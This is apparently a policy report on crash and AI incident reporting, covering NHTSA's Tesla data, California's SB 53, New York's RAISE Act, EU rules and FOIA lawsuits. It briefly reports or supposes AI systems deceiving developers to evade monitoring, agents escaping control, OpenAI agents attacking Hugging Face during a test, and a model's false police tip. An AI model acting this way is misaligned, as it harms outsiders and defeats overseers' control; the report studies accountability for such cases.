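Two other cars, in Florida and Arizona, had stopped in freeway lanes before other vehicles hit them from behind. The system might have braked by mistake, or the driver might have fallen ill. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons and that the Dutch file on its software is also sealed.

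The matches are good evidence that driver assistance was in use, because Tesla itself reported it, but they don't prove that it caused the crashes. Electrek is now asking local police for their records, including any that show whether Tesla gave investigators its raw data or only its interpretation of the data.

NHTSA uses the reports as a starting point for investigations. When it began investigating whether Full Self-Driving broke traffic laws, it cited 14 reports filed under the order, along with 62 complaints and four media reports. It could then demand the details missing from the public file.

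The data may also arrive late. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, October 2025). Electrek noticed that the Vineland crash was missing from the federal data; it appeared in a later release. A watchdog should save each monthly file and compare it with local news, since the company may have broken the reporting rules if a crash never appears.

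### Why the totals can't rank companies

Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes by Electrek's count. This doesn't show that its system is the most dangerous, because the order doesn't require companies to report mileage or the number of cars on the road. Electrek believes that Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance than other carmakers' customers do.

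Tesla's cars may also send the company more crash data. NHTSA warns that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others record little and send nothing. In that case, the manufacturer may depend on the owner to mention that the system was on. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, gives two examples involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when federal crash investigators called.

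Duplicate reports cause smaller errors. One crash can produce an initial report, several updates and sometimes a second company's version. NHTSA adds an incident number to group reports of the same crash, but the number can be wrong or missing if a company enters the vehicle's details incorrectly. Anyone counting crashes should use the latest version of each report, group the reports by incident number, and check the remaining entries for any with nearly the same date and place. Companies have also confused Level 2 systems with automated driving systems.

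NHTSA says the order is meant to help it find defects, not to produce safety scorecards. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That may be enough for NHTSA, but without mileage data the public can't test a company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

### Burden and trade secrets

Manufacturers object to the work of reporting and to the risk that their reports will help competitors. NHTSA has already made large concessions on the workload. It estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and attributes 5,639 hours of that reduction to dropping whole categories of work. The rest comes from fewer reports, new estimates and the expectation that experienced companies will file faster.

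NHTSA expects 110 companies to be covered, so the 19,208 hours average about 175 per company, or roughly a month of one person's time. The hours vary widely between companies, since a few file most of the reports. Even so, this seems a modest burden for companies whose systems drive on public roads.

The trade secret argument is stronger for some data fields than others. Tesla says rivals could use the data to judge how well each version of its software works and to count the crashes involving each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. That is plausible for version numbers, though a customer deciding whether to trust an update would want the same information. Tesla also sought secrecy for material it submitted in NHTSA's audit of its late reports, arguing that the material would reveal how it finds and investigates incidents.

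Crash narratives are harder to defend as trade secrets because other robotaxi companies publish theirs in detail, and Tesla now does too. According to Electrek, Tesla also released details of a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, that showed the driver overriding the system.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may deserve protection, but says that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". The order already requires something close to this, since companies are supposed to bracket only the specific words that need protection. A company could hide a sensor setting and still disclose that the car crossed a median.

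Consumer Reports also wants to change the rule on notice so that a company technically able to receive crash data from its cars must look for crashes and report them. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that notice can come from any source. But a company that doesn't look may not receive notice for weeks, as Ford's cases illustrate.

NHTSA took Tesla's side against The Washington Post in a court dispute over vehicle safety records. In April 2026, a judge accepted that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions were confidential, but not that NHTSA had justified hiding the operating conditions (Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). NHTSA said in May that it would keep reviewing confidentiality claims. In June, Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency why it lets Tesla redact crash details when its chief counsel can reject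 such claims.

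## Making AI developers report incidents

When a robotaxi hits a pole, its operator may have to report the crash to NHTSA, which publishes most of the report online. Frontier AI developers now have to report incidents too, under SB 53 in California and the AI Act in the European Union. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty on January 1, 2027. Under all three laws, the reports go to officials. The public has no right to read those filed in California or New York, and only a weak claim to those filed in the European Union.

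### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
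3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

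Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, breaks into a hospital's network and wipes its records. If repairs cost $40 million and no patient is hurt, the first three categories don't apply. If a patient dies because surgeons couldn't see the records, the developer must report the incident.

Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, can happen without any harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, because otherwise a developer might have to report its own successful safety tests. But the exclusion doesn't cover every test. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, and such a test isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer.

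According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. It might still have qualified if the agents' conduct amounted to "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't define either phrase, and the developer decides first whether they apply.

The reporting duty also excludes very capable models trained with less computing power than the threshold, though SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with them anyway. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must take input from academics and others and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". A watchdog can contribute to that review, but the department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes far more incidents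 than the computing threshold does.

### What a California report contains

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company is slow to discover it. Hoefer reports that Anthropic took about two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, who complained about the delay. Anthropic told them within days or weeks of detecting it. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident, Anthropic could have met California's deadline even though the police waited over two months to hear from the company.

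SB 53 requires OES to collect only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OES could design a longer form, but the statute doesn't require the model's name, its logs, the number of people hurt or the cause. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, whereas under the Standing General Order a car company must update a report if it learns something important.

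SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

OES must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review those from members of the public. A watchdog that files a report should name the category it relies on and explain why the facts fit, since the form must have a place for reasons. The watchdog can also publish its own copy of the report.

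### The exemption from California's records law

SB 53 exempts three sets of documents from the California Public Records Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to OES
- reports assessing catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, which large developers must summarise for OES, normally every three months
- reports from employees under the law's whistleblower provisions.

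The exemption has no end date and covers harmless passages as well as dangerous ones, so OES can refuse to release a ten-year-old report on a problem that the developer fixed within a week.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on access to official records. The Legislature argued that these documents might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, or to delay publication while officials are still responding. It hardly justifies permanently hiding which model was involved or how many people it hurt. In its finding, the Legislature didn't mention trade secrets or the need to encourage candid reporting, two other common arguments for secrecy.

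A watchdog could still try to get a report in four ways:

1. Ask OES to release it voluntarily. California's records law generally lets agencies withhold exempt records without forbidding them to release them.
2. Ask a federal agency. OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the federal government, where FOIA applies. FOIA's Exemption 3 recognises only federal secrecy statutes, so SB 53 can't justify withholding the federal copy. Exemption 4 still might.
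3. Ask whoever received a 24-hour warning. SB 53's exemption covers only incident reports submitted to OES. A police department would probably cite the separate exemption for investigation files, but a public health agency might not have one.
4. Ask the developer, which is free to publish its own report.

The first two depend on an official's choice, and all four require the watchdog to know or guess that a report exists.

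From January 1, 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

These summaries may contain very little. If two companies each report one incident, OES could satisfy the statute with a total of two and a sentence about the type of harm. More detail might identify the companies, because there are few frontier developers. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, since even an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack doesn't count. A watchdog should compare the total with the incidents already in the news and ask OES which of them it considered too minor.

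### Reports from employees

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. But the law only protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, so it doesn't cover reports to journalists, watchdogs or outside evaluators.

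Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who used it, and normally tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

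The whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition of a critical safety incident. It includes theft of weights that damages property without hurting anyone, and it covers models below the computing threshold. An employee could therefore warn the attorney general about an incident that the company doesn't have to report to OES. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed.

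A watchdog approached by an employee should explain these limits before taking any documents. Other California laws may protect some disclosures that SB 53 doesn't, so the employee needs legal advice before handing anything over.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident and the same computing threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

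The main improvement is the deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Suppose engineers learn on Monday morning that an agent has shut down a clinic's network and injured a patient. In New York, the company must report this by Thursday morning, even if its inquiry takes another month. In California, the company might argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the inquiry ended.

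The report's contents and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are the same as in California. The public can also file reports, and Bot Mutiny quotes the state's Department of Financial Services confirming that it will accept them once the law takes effect. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions like California's.

New York also makes large developers register. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, opened the registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The portal is behind a login, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires DIGIT to publish a list of the large developers that have filed. A watchdog can then see which companies accept that the law covers them, and ask about any that are missing.

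Each filing must also list the company's names, its addresses and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's Freedom of Information Law, but not these filings. A records request for a filing therefore has a reasonable chance of succeeding, though the company could claim that parts are confidential.

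New York's exemption for incident reports is as broad as California's. It still applies when DIGIT passes a report to another government body, but only under New York's records law, so a federal agency or another state would have to apply its own rules to its copy.

More of these copies may exist in future. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in small states would learn about risks they couldn't otherwise track. A watchdog might be able to get the reports from a state with a less restrictive public records law, but New York could require other states to promise secrecy before sharing anything.

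DIGIT's yearly summaries start in 2028, a year after California's. They must include anonymized totals and may recommend changes to the law. DIGIT may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. A watchdog could ask it to make developers publish a short account of each incident once the immediate danger has passed. DIGIT doesn't have to agree, but it could do this without a new statute, so the request is worth filing as soon as the law takes effect.

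On November 17, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, for which she was still hiring. The unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and she can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

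### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also tell national authorities where appropriate, and describe possible fixes.

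A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much broader than the American definition, since serious property damage can qualify even if it is below a billion dollars. But it still requires harm, so it would not cover an incident in which an agent escaped from a test and did no damage.

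The Act doesn't define "undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Once a signatory knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

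The code also requires more information in each report than either state law. A company must describe the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model involved and its own response. It must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The report must also include data on related near-misses, though a near-miss alone doesn't have to be reported.

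According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, so the European Commission should have a record of it. California didn't require one. GovAI adds that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with each other.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the confidentiality of what they receive, especially trade secrets and source code. A 2001 EU regulation lets EU citizens and residents request the Commission's documents, so an American watchdog would need a European partner. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

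Europe therefore has no automatic ban on releasing a report, but a request for one would probably take a long time. EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole files are confidential in merger and state aid cases, and the Commission might argue for the same treatment for incident reports. A request for the date, the model and the type of harm would be harder to refuse than one for the full root cause analysis.

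### How the rules compare with car crash reporting

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules | Standing General Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm in defined cases, or certain deception of the developer | Same as SB 53 | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code adds serious cyber breaches | Road crash involving automation that meets the order's severity rules |
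| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; usually 2 to 15 days under the code | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some others |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Same as SB 53 | Incident and possible fixes; the code adds the model, chain of events and root cause | Vehicle, location, conditions, injuries, damage and narrative |
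| Recipient | OES | DIGIT | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | NHTSA |
| Public access | No right to reports; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | No right to reports; anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | No routine publication; the Commission may refuse requests | Monthly download, with up to three fields redacted |

A watchdog that could combine these rules would probably choose New York's deadline, the European code's requirements for what a report must contain, and NHTSA's publication policy. New York's short deadline does little to help outsiders while the reports stay secret.

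### Federal reporting channels

The federal government is building its own reporting channel. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House demanded that developers report incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The White House's AI task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

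According to Hoefer, the task force chose Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design the reporting process. Which office receives the reports will affect what outsiders can get. FOIA covers the Department of War, though the department could classify sensitive reports and withhold them under Exemption 1. FOIA may not cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president.

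The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover control incidents and near-misses that harm nobody outside the company, so they are much broader than the state laws. Developers that follow them preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. A court or regulator can later demand these records. A watchdog can ask a developer whether it follows the practices, and whether it wrote an after-action report on a particular incident.

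Developers can also share their findings with the three agencies. The copies then become federal records, but each agency has grounds for withholding them. NSA has its own secrecy statute, and CISA can protect information that companies voluntarily submit about critical infrastructure. NIST may be the best agency to ask for them, though Exemption 4 would still cover confidential business information.

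Under state law, developers could eventually send more reports to the federal government. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer could then comply with the state's reporting rules by meeting the federal standards. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California might not. California officials could therefore have less information, but a watchdog could request a report more easily because FOIA would apply instead of SB 53's blanket exemption.

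### Whether the bills in Congress would make reports public

The three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in December would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. They differ in what the regulator could do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
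- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm to outsiders.

Creating a federal regulator wouldn't by itself determine whether incident reports are public. Any report held by the Commerce Department would be an agency record, so a watchdog could request it under FOIA unless Congress exempted it. The same applies to reports filed under the AI Incident Reporting Act introduced in June. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would also write their own records, which would be valuable because the company wouldn't control the wording.

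FOIA would still give the public much less than NHTSA does for crashes. Commerce could spend months consulting the developer and then black out most of the report under Exemption 4. A bill meant to inform the public should set a date by which the agency must post reports, and should list the few fields a company may ask to redact. Watchdogs should check new drafts for both provisions and for any clause that invokes Exemption 3. The three bills wouldn't override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to report in California and New York.

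### What companies must tell investors

The fastest rule that leads to a public report comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives companies four business days to report a material cybersecurity incident. The filing, on Form 8-K, describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. Anyone can read it free on the SEC's website. The US attorney general can delay the filing if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

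But the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data. If a developer's agent breaks into another firm, the victim may have to file a report while the developer doesn't. An agent's escape from a test may not count as a cybersecurity incident. Neither company has to file if the damage is too small to matter to its investors, and a company worth a trillion dollars can cause a great deal of harm without reaching that threshold.

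Private companies don't have to file these reports, though Anthropic applied to go public in October 2026. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft already have to file them, and may also discuss AI incidents in the risk sections of their annual reports. However, these sections often describe possible problems without mentioning incidents that have already happened.

Securities filings are therefore a poor way to discover AI incidents. They are more useful once an incident is known, for comparing what the company told investors with what it told customers or regulators.

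### Whether secrecy is necessary

A good incident report might explain exactly how an agent got past a security control. Publishing it before the flaw is fixed could help someone else exploit it. The flaw may also be in another company's software, and fixing it can take months.

This is a strong argument for delaying publication. Security researchers have faced the same problem for years, and many publish a flaw only after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. An AI regulator could do something similar, with extensions for flaws that nobody has fixed. Some details, such as instructions for making a weapon, should never be made public, but the regulator could black them out and release the rest.

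Trade secrets are a better reason to redact a report than to delay it. A description of a developer's training method could help a competitor, but the number of servers an agent broke into is hardly a trade secret. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the safety documents they must publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The Legislature could have applied the same rule to incident reports.

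Getting companies to report candidly is harder. Hoefer points out that an honest report may show what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short. This information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A company that expects its report to be quoted in court may have its lawyers write it, or decide that a doubtful case doesn't have to be reported. Penalties for failing to report help only if officials can find out about the incident some other way.

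Aviation offers two partial solutions that protect people who report incidents while still letting the public learn what happened. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from pilots and others, removes the names and publishes many of them, while the Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for many unintentional violations. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on crashes, but federal law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

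The NASA model would work less well for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If a report described an agent attacking a well-known website, readers could identify the company even with its name removed. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. It also calls for mandatory reporting of near-misses, independent investigations of serious cases, and rules on which data developers must preserve.

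A regulator could reasonably treat harm to outsiders and internal near-misses differently. If a model breaks into someone else's system, the regulator could publish the names of the developer and the model, the date and the type of harm within days, then add a redacted account after 90 days. For an internal near-miss, it could publish a general description and keep the developer's name confidential for longer. Developers would then have less reason to hide the small failures that a regulator most needs to hear about early.

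The regulator would have to decide on each redaction itself. If an agency withholds whatever a company marks as confidential, the company can redact nearly every narrative, as Tesla did in its driver-assistance reports. Under its order, NHTSA still publishes the other fields immediately, so Electrek could match fatal crashes with local news. A watchdog could still learn from an AI incident report with a redacted narrative which company to ask, which model was involved and when the incident happened.

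## Suing for records that the car regulator holds

In its reports of crashes involving driver assistance, Tesla blacks out almost every description of what happened, but NHTSA has the full text. NHTSA also holds early warning data on warranty claims and complaints that the public never sees. A watchdog that wants any of this has to request it under FOIA and, if NHTSA refuses, sue. For years outsiders did well in these lawsuits. Since 2019, when the Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential", companies have found it much easier to keep their records secret.

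### From the request to the courtroom

A narrow request leaves the agency fewer excuses for delay. In 2017 the statistician Randy Whitfield wanted to check a claim by NHTSA about Tesla crash rates. According to *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), a report by his firm, Quality Control Systems Corp., he asked for the mileage and air bag data behind one numbered chart, plus any formulas or adjustments NHTSA had used. Anyone who had worked on the chart would have known which spreadsheet he meant, whereas a request for everything about Autopilot could have covered thousands of emails.

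Leaving personal details out of a request also helps. The Center for Auto Safety sued for the names and addresses of people who had complained to NHTSA. A federal court ruled in 1993 that the complainants' privacy outweighed the public interest, as NHTSA (2003) noted when it rewrote its confidentiality rules.

By the time someone requests records, the company has often already claimed that they are confidential. Under Part 512 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company marks the pages or words it wants to keep secret, then sends NHTSA's chief counsel the full document, a public version and a signed certificate with its reasons.

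On March 3, 2026, for example, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on eight crashes reported under the Standing General Order. In a letter dated March 9, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the chief counsel to withhold everything the company had marked as confidential business information.

NHTSA's chief counsel can reject a company's request to keep records confidential. In 2003 the agency threatened to act against companies that kept making confidentiality claims it had consistently rejected. But FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a digest of rulings, reports that a federal judge found in 2026 that the agency "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions.

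If NHTSA denies the request, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency. A requester who skips the appeal will usually lose the right to sue, unless the agency has missed its own deadline. NHTSA told Whitfield that it expected to reply by April 14, 2017, but it still hadn't replied when he sued on June 28. The denial arrived on July 21.

FOIA lawsuits rarely involve a trial. The agency gives the judge sworn statements and usually a Vaughn index (named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*), which describes each record the agency is withholding and gives the legal ground. The requester looks for entries that are vague or don't fit the exemption claimed, and then each side asks the judge to rule based on the written filings.

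The sworn statements deserve as much attention as the index. In March 2026 a judge refused to accept that a medical journal's records were confidential, because the official vouching for this hadn't explained how they knew the journal's privacy practices. The agency got another chance to supply the evidence, so a requester who challenges a weak statement may delay the final ruling without obtaining the records.

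The company can also join the case to defend its secrets, which lawyers call intervening. It can then supply evidence that the agency lacks, and appeal when the agency would rather stop. When the Center for Auto Safety sued the Treasury in 2011 over the Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies, the department released more than 65,000 pages. But four years later it was still withholding about 452 whole documents and parts of 90 more at GM's request, and all or part of another 284 for Chrysler, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Auto Safety v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2015).

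### The fight over early warning data

Public Citizen's president, Joan Claybrook, had helped get the early warning law passed. The group wanted the reports made public because NHTSA had overlooked warnings about the Firestone tires in its own files. Public Citizen told the court that an analyst at the insurer State Farm sent the agency details of 21 tire failures in July 1998 and reported another 45 in 1999. NHTSA opened its first inquiry in March 2000, after a Texas television reporter exposed the problem.

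At first NHTSA seemed to favour openness. In April 2002 it proposed a presumption that releasing consumer complaints and warranty claims would not hurt a company's competitive position, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Petition for Reconsideration of Rules Categorically Exempting Early Warning Information from Disclosure*, which several groups signed. The final rule of July 2003 instead declared warranty claims, field reports, consumer complaints and most production figures confidential as whole classes, so a company no longer had to justify keeping any of them secret.

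NHTSA gave three main reasons. Rivals could use the figures for misleading comparisons. They could also learn which parts worked well without paying for the research. And manufacturers might collect or submit less information if they expected NHTSA to publish it. Many businesses added that publication would hurt the companies that worked hardest at collecting complaints.

That last point is valid, but it applies equally to Tesla's large share of the driver assistance crash reports, which NHTSA publishes with a warning about comparisons. The safety groups suggested a similar disclaimer for the early warning data. They also pointed out that NHTSA had generally released the same kinds of records during defect investigations, and that the industry hadn't contested this.

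Public Citizen sued in 2004, and Judge Richard Leon ruled twice in 2006. On March 31 he struck down the classes of records that NHTSA had declared confidential, because the agency had never told the public it was considering them. Public Citizen's *Court Strikes Down Transportation Department Rule Denying Access* (2006) quotes his description of the change as a "surprise switcheroo". But Leon also held that NHTSA could declare whole classes confidential if it gave proper notice. He didn't decide whether complaints or warranty claims were in fact confidential.

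The second ruling, on July 31, was on a much broader claim by the Rubber Manufacturers Association, which represents tire makers. The association argued that the early warning law itself kept all the data, including reports of deaths, secret under Exemption 3. Leon rejected this, and the association appealed.

The appeal depended on how to read one phrase in the early warning law, which bars NHTSA from disclosing the data "pursuant to section 30167(b)" unless disclosure would help it deal with defects and recalls. Section 30167(b) requires the agency to publish certain defect information without waiting for a request, and describes this duty as additional to FOIA. The tire makers wanted the court to apply the restriction to every kind of disclosure. They argued that it would otherwise have no effect, because section 30167(b) already contained the same condition.

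In July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against them. Garland (2008), in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Association*, wrote for the court that the restriction covered only disclosures under section 30167(b) and left FOIA alone. The tire makers' version would have required the judges to ignore the reference to that section. Nor was the restriction necessarily useless. Section 30167(b) told NHTSA when it had to publish information, but didn't clearly forbid it to publish in other cases, and Congress may have wanted to close that gap. (The case is also known as *Public Citizen v. Peters*.)

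NHTSA had agreed with Public Citizen about Exemption 3 all along. It still kept the data secret while the appeal was pending, according to Public Citizen's *Court Upholds Public Access to Crash Data* (2008). The tire makers lost, but the appeal kept even the death reports from the public for two more years.

Public Citizen's first victory didn't last. In 2007 NHTSA gave notice properly and brought the confidential classes back. The early warning data now divides like this:

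| Data | Can the public see it? |
| --- | --- |
| Claims and notices of deaths and injuries | Yes, without the last six characters of the vehicle identification number |
| Totals of property damage claims | Yes |
| Production figures for cars and other light vehicles | Yes |
| Production figures for other vehicles, tires and child seats | No |
| Warranty claims | No |
| Field reports, both totals and copies | No |
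| Consumer complaints made to the company | No |
| Lists of tires with the same internal construction but different names or treads | No |

A watchdog can use the open production figures to calculate death and injury claims per car. But a defect would often appear first in the closed classes of data, since a part usually leads to complaints and warranty repairs before it kills anyone. Whitfield wanted the tire data for this sort of work. The Safety Record's *Judge Orders NHTSA To Revisit Early Warning Records Rulemaking* (2006) describes his finding that tire-related deaths in Ford Explorers rose again in 2003 and 2004, despite two recalls. The early warning data might have shown which tires were failing.

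A defect investigation can make some of the same information public, as happened with Tesla's complaint total when NHTSA closed its phantom braking case. A watchdog that can't get complaint totals through FOIA may therefore do better to petition for an investigation and wait for the closing summary.

### Air bags and the meaning of "confidential"

Companies more often rely on Exemption 4. Congress did not define the word "confidential" in that exemption, and for most of the law's history its meaning depended on why the government had the information.

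Under the 1974 ruling in *National Parks v. Morton*, an agency that wanted to withhold information a company had been required to submit normally had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In 1992 the appeals court in Washington made it easier to withhold information that companies gave voluntarily. An agency could do so if the company didn't customarily release the information to the public.

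The Center for Auto Safety lost its air bag case because of this distinction. In December 1997, after air bags had killed or seriously injured children, NHTSA directed nine manufacturers and importers to answer detailed questions about the air bags in cars sold from 1990 to 1998. The agency then published an industry-wide analysis. In January 1999, the Center requested the details for each model, such as how the maker had folded the bag and how quickly it inflated. It needed them partly to comment on a proposed air bag rule, according to Kessler, the district judge. Car makers and their suppliers joined the suit to oppose release.

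Clarence Ditlow, the Center's director, believed that an unusual air bag design in one Nissan model from 1994 and early 1995 had probably blinded at least 30 people. Owners who knew about such a problem could ask for a switch to turn the air bag on and off.

NHTSA had ordered the companies to answer, and none of them challenged the order. But the agency had failed to get clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so the courts treated the answers as voluntary and applied the easier test for keeping them secret. The appeals court upheld the withholding in March 2001, though it rejected part of the lower court's reasoning on trade secrets, according to The News Media & The Law's *Secret air bag design data defeat public's safety interest* (2001).

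The ruling makes some sense, since the missing clearance left the companies free to refuse. But the result was perverse, because the public lost access to safety data through a mistake that only NHTSA could have prevented.

### The Supreme Court's easier test

The Supreme Court largely abolished the distinction in June 2019, which helped companies. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The newspaper won in the trial court, and the department decided not to appeal. A grocery trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, then joined the case, appealed and won.

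The Court held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary. It rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm, which lower courts had applied for 45 years.

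Requesters still have one argument about harm. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency can withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by a FOIA exemption, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Several judges have held that, for Exemption 4, the agency must explain how release would genuinely damage the company's business. This requirement is less demanding than the old test, but an agency can't satisfy it just by repeating that the company wants the record kept secret.

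Tesla has done well since the change. In September 2025, the court in *Greenspan v. DOT* let the Transportation Department keep Tesla material secret. In the Washington Post's lawsuit over driver assistance crashes, the court reached a more mixed result on March 25, 2026, and gave a useful explanation of how the new test works.

Tesla had joined the Post's case to argue against release. The judge found gaps in NHTSA's own evidence, because neither Tesla's requests for secrecy nor the agency's decisions to grant them proved that the information was confidential. But Tesla's filing supplied the missing evidence for the crash narratives and software versions, so NHTSA could withhold both.

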